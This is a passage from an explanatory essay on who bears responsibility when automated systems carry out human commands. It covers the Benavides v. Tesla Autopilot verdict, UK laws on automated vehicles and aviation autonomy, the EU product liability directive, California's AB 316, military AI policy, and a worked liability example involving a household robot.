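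When McGee pressed the accelerator, he gave the car a command. In a motion filed after the trial, Tesla (2025) argued that no other car would have stopped "when the driver was telling it to 'go.'" This argument is close to the last-commander principle. But pressing the pedal not only made the car go faster, as McGee wanted; it also stopped the cruise control from braking, which he does not seem to have realised. The two sides disagreed about whether it also disabled the separate emergency brake. As in the leading account of Strasbourg, the machine received a clear command that had more effects than the person giving it understood.

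Some of McGee's ignorance was careless. The owner's manual warned that the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, and only with a fully attentive driver. Tesla says he never read it, which the plaintiffs disputed. The car also displayed a reminder to keep his hands on the wheel each time he switched the feature on. In three months he had 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot stopped working because he had ignored its warnings. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and carried on with Autopilot. He had already had one strikeout on the drive that ended in the crash.

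Tesla may have caused some of McGee's misunderstanding. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, later concluded that the name "Autopilot" was misleading because it suggests that the driver is not in control. Before McGee bought his car, Tesla released a partly staged commercial which claimed that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. In 2016 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that the car would know when it was about to hit something dense, whatever the object was. There is no evidence that McGee saw the commercial or heard Musk, but he had probably watched videos online or on Tesla's website, including one of people driving with their hands off the wheel.

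Tesla also let drivers use Autopilot on roads that its manual ruled out. When a machine accepts an order, people can reasonably take that as a sign that it is fit to carry the order out, and a paragraph in the manual is weak evidence to the contrary if the machine accepts such orders every day.

### The verdict and the damages

According to Midpage's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2025), the judge rejected the claims that Tesla had manufactured the car badly and negligently misrepresented it before the case went to trial. That left the jury to decide whether the design was defective and whether Tesla had failed to warn people properly. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads, monitored drivers' attention better and made the car brake for obstacles outside its lane.

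On 1 August 2025, after less than a day of deliberation, the eight jurors found Tesla partly to blame. According to Axios' *Tesla ordered to pay millions over deadly Autopilot crash* (2025), they reasoned that Autopilot had enabled McGee to take his eyes off the road and had then failed to warn him that it was ending. They put 67 per cent of the fault on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) records.

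The jury valued the losses of Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million and Angulo's at $70 million. Tesla's 33 per cent share of these amounts is about $19.5 million and $23.1 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*.

The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages. The law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) quotes the jury instruction on gross negligence, which described conduct so reckless that it amounted to "a conscious disregard or indifference" to people's lives, safety or rights. A company can therefore have to pay much more than its share of the losses. Tesla bore a third of the fault but owes about $243 million, nearly twice the $129 million at which the jury valued the losses.

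Tesla asked the judge, Beth Bloom, to set the verdict aside. It argued that McGee alone had caused the crash, and that Florida law in any case limits punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, or about $128 million, which would reduce the total to about $170 million. Bloom refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026). Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) reports that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer before the trial. Tesla has taken the case to a federal appeals court. Curley's *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the plaintiffs urged that court to uphold the verdict, arguing that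 the jury had heard enough to conclude that McGee was wrong about Autopilot's safety because he had been misled.

The plaintiffs' case is weakest in linking McGee's misunderstanding to the crash. Their own experts accepted that he might have been distracted and crashed even without Autopilot, and other drivers have run the same stop sign in cars that lacked it. If he would have reached for his phone in any car, his beliefs about this one did not cause the crash. One of the experts, Mary Cummings, thought he reached for it because he felt the car would compensate for his inattention. He had not said this himself before the trial, but his remark about trusting the technology supports her view.

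The jury's division of fault is still reasonable. Both sides agreed that McGee was better placed than Tesla to prevent the crash in the last five seconds before it happened. But during the preceding three months, Tesla had records of his misuse and could have restricted his access to Autopilot.

### Expecting too much and too little

It is hard to say how common McGee's mistake is. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, or 7 per cent, thought the car could drive itself. But McGee knew that his car could not drive itself, so this survey would not have detected his mistake. It would be more useful to ask drivers about particular situations, such as whether the car will brake for a parked vehicle while they are pressing the accelerator.

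NHTSA studied crashes and found that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, while its control over the car and its ease of use encouraged them to trust it. In crashes across all versions of the hardware, drivers had taken evasive action late or not at all. This shows that they were not paying attention, but it doesn't establish what they believed Autopilot could do. Cummings conceded that she had no scientific study showing that the name or the on-screen message confused people.

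Users of other robots may misplace their trust for similar reasons. A person who gives a careless order may assume that the robot will object to any mistake in it. The models that Yeke and colleagues tested usually went ahead with defective instructions, so this assumption would usually be wrong.

People can also expect too little of a machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss the systems that steer airliners away from each other when they come dangerously close. Pilots normally defer to these systems in a split-second emergency but can override them, for example when the other pilot is obviously ignoring his own system. A pilot who underrates the system may override it when he should let it act.

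Unlike that pilot, someone who distrusts a robot may give it no command at all. Suppose the care-home robot can detect falls and call for help. The night nurse remembers that an older model missed them, so she leaves this one switched off, and a resident who has fallen lies on the floor for three hours. Nobody ordered the robot to do anything, so the last-commander principle doesn't apply, but the knowledge condition does. The nurse is to blame if the home had told her that the new model worked, and the home is to blame if it hadn't.

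Misplaced trust can also stop people from intervening. A nurse who sees the robot carrying hot soup towards a wet patch of floor may say nothing because she assumes it can detect water. Like Vasquez, she could be at fault only for failing to step in, and in her case that depends on whether she had any good reason for her assumption.

### The tracing condition

Ordinary moral thinking already has a way to assign responsibility when people did not know what they were doing. A drunk driver may be incapable of controlling his car when he hits someone, but he is responsible because he chose to drink, knowing that he would drive. Philosophers call this tracing. If somebody had secretly drugged his tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

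Tracing usually concerns one person's earlier and later acts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend it to systems that involve many people and machines. They hold that a system is under meaningful human control only if at least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying it meets two requirements:

- She understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
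- She understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately blame or praise her for those effects.

Their separate "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts in its environment.

One person has to meet both requirements of the tracing condition, and Benavides suggests why. Tesla's engineers presumably knew Autopilot's limits, but the company regarded driving as the driver's responsibility. McGee accepted that responsibility but misjudged the car, so neither side had both kinds of understanding that the condition calls for.

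Such a system may still meet the condition that people be "in a position to understand", because McGee could have read the manual and the engineers could have reflected on their own responsibility. If these possibilities are enough, almost any machine with a manual meets the condition. The condition needs a limit on how much effort reaching that understanding can require.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set part of that limit by assigning duties to both users and designers. Users have a duty to check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot who could have checked but didn't is responsible if he later cannot avoid a collision. Designers have a duty not to make such checks impossible or unduly difficult. If a pilot did everything he should have, responsibility may lie with the designers, inspectors or mechanics he relied on. By this standard, the Strasbourg crew should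 have checked the mode, but a panel that could show both "3.3" and "33" in the same place made the check harder than necessary.

The tracing condition competes directly with the last-commander principle. Under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, a person can be in control without being the immediate cause of the harm or close to it in space or time. A system used by an ignorant commander may therefore remain under human control because one of its designers understands it and accepts responsibility. But the condition requires only one such person, so a court cannot use it to divide the blame among several people.

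The principle that responsibility falls on the last person to give an order is more useful before an accident than after one, because it can help decide whether to deploy a robot. A care home isn't ready to let a robot handle medicine until its manager can name someone who knows what mistakes the robot makes and accepts that families may blame them for those mistakes.

### Training

Training is the obvious way to help commanders understand what a robot can do. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, requires the armed services to train operators and commanders and to review that training periodically. The training must ensure that they understand what a system's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes with it. The directive also calls for controls that trained operators can readily understand.

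Training reduces ignorance and also changes who is to blame for the ignorance that remains. A commander who was taught a weapon's limits and ignored them is careless, but her service is mainly at fault if it gave her the weapon without training her.

Commanders have a daunting amount to learn before they use an autonomous weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on what a general would have to consider. She must know the weapon's range, accuracy and explosive power, and whether it can comply with the law in that particular battle. She must also know how much supervision it requires, whether her staff can switch it off at once, whether the enemy could take it over and how well its operators are trained. Requiring her to consider all this does not ensure that she can. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that people who depend on computers may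 feel less responsible for the results, so training also has to teach commanders that they are responsible for the weapon's actions.

Even good training provides only general knowledge. A pilot can pass every test on the two descent modes and still be wrong about which one the autopilot is in. Nobody can give every motorist and householder the training an officer gets, either.

### Murphy and Woods's laws

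Robin Murphy, a roboticist, and David Woods, who studies how people work with complex systems, put more of the burden on whoever deploys the robot. In 2009 they proposed three laws of responsible robotics as a realistic alternative to Asimov's. Under the first, people may not deploy a robot unless the robot and the people working with it together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. Under the second, a robot must respond to people in ways appropriate to their roles. Under the third, it must have enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as it can hand over control smoothly to others.

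The rule on deployment deals with misunderstanding better than a standard for machines alone, because it covers the robot and its users as one system. Under this rule, a robot that works exactly as designed can still fail if its users are likely to misunderstand it. Murphy and Woods also thought that designers could not excuse themselves by calling an event unpredictable, because designers can be sure that some disturbance will occur and can prepare for it. The same is true of misunderstandings. Designers could be sure that some driver would trust the car too much, even though nobody could have predicted that McGee would drop his phone.

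McGee's car also failed the requirement for a smooth handover. Autopilot shut itself off, with a visual alert, about 1.65 seconds before the collision. At 62 miles per hour, the car covered about 150 feet in that time. A driver who was looking at the floor had no realistic chance of taking over.

Much depends on what counts as the highest standards. Tesla maintained that its car met or exceeded every industry standard in 2019, and that no car then on sale had all the features its critics wanted. If the standards are only those the industry has adopted, a whole industry can comply while its customers still misunderstand its products. Murphy and Woods demanded more than minimal legal compliance, and suggested that developers ask what a group of expert engineers would write about their robot after an accident. That question is good for a designer to ask, but a court would need a more definite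 test.

### Robots that state their limits

A robot can also tell the commander about its limits before it acts. This can inform people who have had no training, and it can supply details that training leaves out, such as which mode the robot is in.

McGee's car did some of this. Besides the reminder about his hands, it displayed an alert that the cruise control would not brake. The alert appeared about 66 seconds before the crash, and he drove on with his foot on the accelerator. Either he didn't notice it, or he didn't take it to mean that the car might hit something. The reminder about his hands was the same on every trip, and people soon stop reading messages that never change.

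A useful statement has to describe what the robot will fail to do with this order and reach the commander while she can still change her mind. "Always supervise this robot" is too general to help, because it applies to every task. "I can't tell whether anyone has taken these tablets" would have corrected the nurse who thought the robot checked this. If a mistake could do serious harm, the robot should wait for a reply, but the statement then becomes a kind of question and has the same drawbacks as one.

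The robot can state only the limits that its makers know about and are willing to disclose. Even when it can recognise that an order is outside its limits, a warning may not be enough. Tesla's manual said that Autosteer was unsuitable for roads like McGee's. If a car can tell what sort of road it is on, it could keep Autosteer off on unsuitable roads, which would protect people on the roadside even if the driver ignores every message.

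### Is the ignorant commander reckless?

The main objection to excusing ignorant commanders is that giving orders to a dangerous machine without understanding it is reckless, so the commander is responsible anyway. Tesla made a similar argument, writing that manufacturers do not insure the world against reckless drivers. *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict* (Kang, 2026) reports that a manufacturers' trade association has told the appeals court that the verdict against Tesla would improperly punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless behaviour.

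The objection is right about some commanders. A nurse who knows she has never learned how the robot handles medicine, but orders it to fill the trays anyway, takes a risk she can recognise. She is to blame for that, even though she could not have predicted which tablet the robot would misplace. The more harm a robot can do, the more its commander should learn about it before using it.

But recklessness normally means ignoring a known risk, and people who misunderstand a robot often think they understand it. The nurse who believed the brochure did not know she was taking a risk. If she should have been more suspicious, she was careless, which is a lesser fault. If she had no reason for suspicion, she was not at fault at all. Calling every ignorant commander reckless would also reward makers for misleading their customers, because the better they concealed a danger, the more blame would fall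 on the people who believed them.

Even a reckless commander may not be the only one responsible. The jury put two-thirds of the fault on McGee but still ordered Tesla to pay punitive damages. His recklessness was so predictable that it did little to excuse the company. In three months, the car had recorded 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot shut off because he ignored its warnings, yet he could still turn it back on after a brief stop.

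Tesla replies that almost any safety feature will encourage a few people to take risks, and that makers will stop offering such features if they have to pay for the harm those people cause. This is a serious worry where a feature prevents more harm than it causes and nobody could easily make it safer. It is less persuasive here, because restricting Autopilot to suitable roads would still have let drivers use it on the highways it was designed for. The parties disputed at trial whether Tesla could reasonably have done this in 2019.

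The objection also depends on who is asking for compensation. The first trial over a death linked to Autopilot involved a driver who had been drinking, and the jury found that Tesla was not to blame, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. A person who misuses a machine has a weak claim to compensation if it injures him. Benavides Leon and Angulo, by contrast, were standing beside a parked car and had given no orders.

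## How current law and military policy divide responsibility

The jury that divided the blame between McGee and Tesla applied general rules on negligence and defective products. Elsewhere, lawmakers and defence ministries have begun to write rules specifically for machines that act on their own. Under these rules, responsibility more often depends on who could have intervened, or on who built the machine or put it into service, and seldom on who gave the last command.

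### The person in the driving seat

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* comes close to reversing the last-commander principle for cars. Someone who switches on a self-driving system gives the car its last command. While the system drives, the Act calls her a "user-in-charge", meaning someone who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it but is not controlling it. She is immune from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives, such as when it runs a red light.

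The company behind the system is responsible instead. Shakespeare Martineau's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, a law firm's summary, explains that every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which is responsible for how the vehicle drives and will be named on a public register. A regulator can fine the entity, order it to put matters right or withdraw the vehicle's authorisation, but the entity is not convicted of running the light as a driver would be.

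To qualify, a car must pass the self-driving test. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) explains that the car must have a feature intended to let it travel autonomously, and that the feature must be able to do so safely and legally. According to Mondaq's *Robotaxis, ADAS And The Regulatory Framework For Self-driving Vehicles In Great Britain*, a vehicle travels autonomously only if its own equipment controls it and nobody monitors the vehicle or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. Vasquez and McGee would get no immunity under this definition, because Uber and Tesla both relied on a person to watch the road.

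The immunity has exceptions, and most concern things the user-in-charge can still control. If the car signals her to take over and the time allowed runs out, she loses her protection, unless the offence results from the vehicle failing to behave as its authorisation requires at that stage. She can also commit an offence by walking away from the car when it is illegally parked, or by tampering with it so that the system works where it is not authorised. The immunity also does not cover being drunk, because a driver's condition is not part of the way a vehicle drives.

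For other purposes, the law treats her as the driver, but Parliament added that this does not make her the cause of anything the car does unless she in fact caused it. That provision contradicts the idea that whoever starts a machine necessarily causes everything it does.

The Act also covers what happens when the user-in-charge takes over from the system. If the system swerves into the wrong lane and she grabs the wheel, she becomes the last person to have given the car a command, and the last-commander principle would make her responsible for what follows. Under the Act, she remains immune if the offence results from what the car did earlier and she drove as well as a careful and competent driver would have in the circumstances.

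However, she has to prove that she was the user-in-charge at the time and, in most cases, that the period for taking over had not ended. Proof of both will usually depend on the car's records, which the company is likely to hold. She keeps her immunity even if the government has withdrawn the car's authorisation, provided she could not reasonably be expected to know.

These rules concern criminal offences. Under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, an injured pedestrian can claim from the car's insurer without proving that anyone was at fault. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The insurer need not pay the person in charge if the accident was entirely due to her negligence in letting the car start driving itself when this was inappropriate, but her careless last command does not prevent the pedestrian from claiming.

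Some vehicles will have no user-in-charge and will need a licensed operator as well as a self-driving entity. The Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* gives the operator the tasks other than driving, such as keeping the vehicle roadworthy and responding to breakdowns. A passenger who tells such a car where to go gives it its last command but has neither the operator's duties nor the self-driving entity's.

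Parliament also tried to prevent misunderstandings caused by makers. The Department for Transport's *Protecting marketing terms for automated vehicles* (2026) reports that in July 2026 ministers laid regulations reserving words such as "self-driving", "driverless" and "autonomous" for authorised or listed vehicles. Breaking the marketing rules can lead to two years in prison. "Autopilot" is not a reserved word, but a separate offence covers any marketing likely to make people think that an unauthorised vehicle can drive itself.

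No driver can use the immunity yet, because it depends on an authorisation scheme that does not exist. CMS, in *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, expects full implementation in the second half of 2027. Gardner (2026), in *Automated vehicles government launches self driving pilot scheme*, describes an interim scheme that lets companies run vehicles on public roads without a safety driver. As of 24 September 2026, insurers were still waiting for the consultation on the wider framework, according to Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

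The Act's fairness will depend on some of the missing details. The Department for Transport has left this wider framework to cover how control is safely handed back to the user-in-charge. If cars can demand that she take over within a few seconds, the exception for ignored demands could shift much of the blame back to someone who had been told she didn't need to watch the road.

### Aircraft that somebody can still steer

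In *Aviation Autonomy* (2026), the Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises the government on law reform, treats a person who oversees an aircraft flying automatically, and can change its course at any time, as its remote pilot. In the Commission's view, she should have broadly the same legal responsibilities as a pilot on board. By contrast, a user-in-charge can take control of her car but is not responsible for how it drives.

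The difference makes sense if the two people have different jobs. A remote pilot's job is to supervise the flight. A self-driving car can pass its test only if nobody needs to supervise it from moment to moment, so blaming the person in the seat for not supervising it would defeat the purpose of authorising it.

Being able to intervene matters more here than having given an order. If one employee sends out a delivery drone and another monitors it and can redirect it, the second is the remote pilot, even if she never gives it a command. Her role is close to the supervision that the UK Ministry of Defence required in 2011 to make up for the weakness of its predictability assumption.

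The definition becomes harder to defend when one person supervises many aircraft. The Law Commission considered a separate role of "flight supervisor" but decided that this person would still be a remote pilot, since she could override the system. It recommended that, if the regulator allows the practice, the law should make clear that one person can pilot several aircraft at once. But a pilot who can redirect any one of twelve drones may be unable to redirect two that get into trouble at the same time. The commission recognised that further safeguards would be necessary. Without a limit on her workload, a pilot could easily be blamed for a system she cannot control.

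If no remote pilot can intervene, the flight is autonomous, and responsibility shifts towards the operator, the company or person running the flights. Existing rules for the middle category of risk, in which an operator needs permission for its flights, require the operator to assign duties such as avoiding collisions. The commission thought it would be difficult to assign these duties to any individual if there was no pilot. It recommended that the operator should instead have to choose an aircraft that can avoid collisions and obey the limits of the permission.

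For the highest-risk flights, including those carrying passengers, the commission gave only a view, because it is still unclear what duties such flights would involve. It broadly thought the remote pilot's responsibilities should pass to the operator, which could delegate the practical work but would keep the legal responsibility. An employee who typed in the destination and pressed "start" would have given the last command, but her employer would be legally responsible for the safety of the flight.

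These proposals concern safety duties. Aviation law already makes an aircraft's owner or operator pay for most injuries and damage on the ground, even without proof of fault, and the commission expects that to continue. It also recommended compulsory flight recorders for autonomous drones and, if aircraft are allowed to switch between piloted and autonomous flight, rules on who is responsible before, during and after each switch.

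The commission's treatment of deliberate harm resembles the old doctrine of the innocent agent. The commission wants a criminal offence of giving false information that endangers aircraft to cover anyone who deploys an automated system for that purpose, even if the system devises the exact message. Someone who deployed the same system for an honest purpose would not commit this offence.

The Law Commission published *Aviation autonomy* on 20 May 2026. Its recommendations are for the government to consider, and ministers have six months from publication to give an interim response and a year to give a full one. The report is therefore not a statement of the law in late 2026.

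### Defective products in the European Union

Most robots are neither cars nor aircraft, and a person hurt by one will often have to rely on the general law on defective products. The European Union has rewritten that law in Directive 2024/2853, which covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into their national law by the same date. Products marketed earlier remain under a 1985 directive, so two identical robots may come under different rules.

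Under the new directive, software is a product, whether it comes installed in a robot or is downloaded, unless it is free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a robot's planning program causes an injury, the injured person can claim against the robot's manufacturer and possibly against the company that supplied the program as a component. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, an importer or the manufacturer's representative may be liable too.

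Claimants do not have to prove that a company was careless. They have to prove three things:

- The product was defective, because it did not offer the safety that people may expect or that the law requires.
- They suffered damage of a kind the directive covers, such as an injury or harm to private property.
- The defect caused the damage.

Under the directive, courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use a product, including some misuse. The introductory text gives the example of a person losing concentration while using machinery. Giving a robot an incomplete order seems at least as foreseeable. A manual that tells people to speak precisely would not solve the problem, because a warning alone does not make an otherwise defective product safe.

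A defect in a language model can be very hard to prove, so the directive helps the claimant. Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to do so, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume this if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent such damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

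A manufacturer can still be liable after its product passes an inspection, although the UK Ministry of Defence thought certification would free designers from liability. It can also be liable when a machine learned its behaviour after sale. A court must consider the product's ability to go on learning, and the manufacturer can be liable for defects in updates it controls. These rules answer part of Matthias's concern about learning machines, at least for compensation. But a manufacturer generally has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the product was under the manufacturer's control, although member states may remove that defence in some cases.

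The directive therefore rejects the strong form of the last-commander principle, under which the last commander alone is responsible. If a defect and someone else's careless order together cause an injury, the manufacturer still owes the injured person full compensation. The directive does not make the commander pay anything, so a claim against her depends on national negligence law.

After leaving the EU, Britain did not have to adopt this directive. The Law Commission began a separate review of product liability in 2025, and thinks the review should make claims about automation and AI more certain.

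### The defence that California removed

California has a narrower law, Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026. If a person or company is sued over harm allegedly caused by an AI system they developed, modified or used, they may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously.

A robot's behaviour therefore cannot relieve the people behind it of legal responsibility, but the law does not specify which of them are responsible. A nurse who used the care-home robot, the home that changed its settings and the company that developed it could all be defendants, and none could blame the robot as an independent wrongdoer.

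Under Assembly Bill 316, a defendant may still offer evidence about what caused the harm, whether anybody could have foreseen it and how much others were at fault. The bill is therefore compatible with the weak form of the last-commander principle but does not support the strong one.

Barring a company from arguing that the robot decided on its own may have a modest practical effect. The company can still argue that it tested the robot carefully and could not have predicted the accident. These arguments often rest on the same facts as the barred one, but they concern what the company knew and did, which a claimant can investigate and challenge.

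### British forces

The UK Ministry of Defence's current rules on AI are in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which it published in November 2024. They put into practice five ethical principles that the ministry announced in 2022. Two of these, responsibility and understanding, are directly relevant to paragraph 510 of the 2011 note.

Under the principle of responsibility, the armed forces must establish which humans are responsible for an AI system and how they will control it from development until withdrawal. Suppliers may also be responsible for parts of the system. In its 2022 explanation, the ministry added that nobody should use a system without clear lines of responsibility, and that the person designated as responsible should not accept that responsibility unless she is satisfied that she can exercise enough control given the risks.

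This limits the last-commander principle considerably. An officer can still be responsible for an order, but the armed forces have to settle other people's responsibilities before she gives it. Responsibility is also meant to follow control. If she cannot control a weapon well enough for the mission, she should refuse the responsibility, whereas Champagne and Tonkens would let her accept it as a condition of her post.

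The principle of understanding requires the people who work with an AI system to understand it well enough for their roles. For a commander, that can include knowing where she should not use it and how it tends to fail. Its designers must also design it to be understandable. The principle is a version of the knowledge condition. Like the training rules in the American Directive 3000.09, it places much of the burden on the organisation.

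JSP 936 is internal policy, so it gives an injured civilian no legal claim. It also does not replace criminal law, under which an officer may be guilty of a war crime regardless of how the ministry defines her role. It is most useful before an accident, when it gives an officer grounds to object to a system she does not understand. Officers may not always feel free to object, however, especially in a war.

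### The talks in Geneva

Countries have discussed similar rules for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. Under one, humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". This applies across a weapon's whole life. Under another, armed forces should operate such weapons within "a responsible chain of human command and control".

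Like paragraph 510, the principles keep responsibility with people. A chain of command includes more people than the one who gives the last order, and a weapon's life cycle begins long before anyone orders it to attack, so the principles allow an officer to be held responsible for her order and her superiors for choosing the weapon. They don't specify how to divide responsibility between the officer and her superiors, and they are not binding.

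The convention's expert group built on this work in a final report containing "elements for an instrument", which negotiators could have used as the basis for a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), issued with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, urged governments to begin negotiating a binding protocol at the convention's review conference in November 2026 and to finish within a year. The three groups warned that autonomous weapons could erode accountability for breaches of the laws of war.

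Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, tried and failed to secure negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report in Mint. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision.

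The agreement reached in Geneva leaves existing law in place, including the rules on superior orders and command responsibility, and does not resolve the problem that the ministry recognised in 2011. During the conference, the International Committee of the Red Cross warned that autonomous weapons can be unpredictable, unlike a bullet fired from a gun. A treaty could require commanders to use only weapons whose effects they can predict, but the agreement does not guarantee a treaty.

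### Soup in the passage

Householders will encounter the civilian rules first. Suppose a woman is cooking for guests and tells her new robot to put a pan of hot soup "somewhere out of the way". Her command is underspecified, because it matters where the soup goes. The robot could have asked her, but its manufacturer set it to choose any free space within reach. It puts the pan on the floor of an unlit passage, where a guest trips over it and burns his leg.

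His medical bills and lost wages come to 30,000 euros or dollars, and a court values his pain at 70,000. Suppose the court would put 60 per cent of the fault on the manufacturer and 40 per cent on the householder.

If the accident happens in the EU, and the robot was marketed after 9 December 2026, the guest can sue the manufacturer under the new directive. He has to prove that the robot was defective. The robot worked as its designers intended, so the presumption about obvious malfunctions probably won't help him. His better argument is that people are entitled to expect a household robot not to leave boiling soup on a dark floor, and that the manufacturer could easily foresee vague orders. He can ask the court to make the manufacturer disclose how the robot chose the passage.

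If the guest's claim succeeds, the manufacturer owes him the full 100,000, assuming that national law allows compensation for his pain. The householder's vague order does not reduce his award. National law determines whether the manufacturer can recover part of the money from her, but the guest does not have to wait for that to be decided.

In California, the guest would probably sue both the manufacturer and the householder. Assembly Bill 316 stops the manufacturer from arguing that the robot chose the passage autonomously, and it stops the householder too, because she used the robot. But the manufacturer can still argue that her order was careless, and she can argue that she had no reason to expect the robot to put soup on the floor.

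Under an older Californian rule, a defendant who is partly at fault can be liable for all of the bills and lost wages, but only for its own share of the compensation for pain. The manufacturer therefore owes at most 30,000 + 0.6 × 70,000 = 72,000. The guest can recover the other 28,000 only from the householder. If she has neither insurance nor savings, he loses it, whereas in the EU he could have recovered everything from the manufacturer.

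The result changes if the robot asks, "Should I put the hot soup on the worktop or on the passage floor?" and she says, "The passage." Her command is now specific, so it is much harder to call the robot defective. The guest may have no claim under the directive and would have to sue her for negligence under national law. A California court would probably also hold her mainly responsible, and she could not defend herself by saying the robot acted on its own.

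If the robot does not ask and the householder trips over the soup herself, her order counts against her in both places. California would reduce her compensation in proportion to her fault, leaving her with 60,000 of the 100,000. The directive lets a court reduce or refuse compensation when the injured person was also at fault, so the manufacturer can cite her vague order against her claim, though it could not cite it against the guest's.
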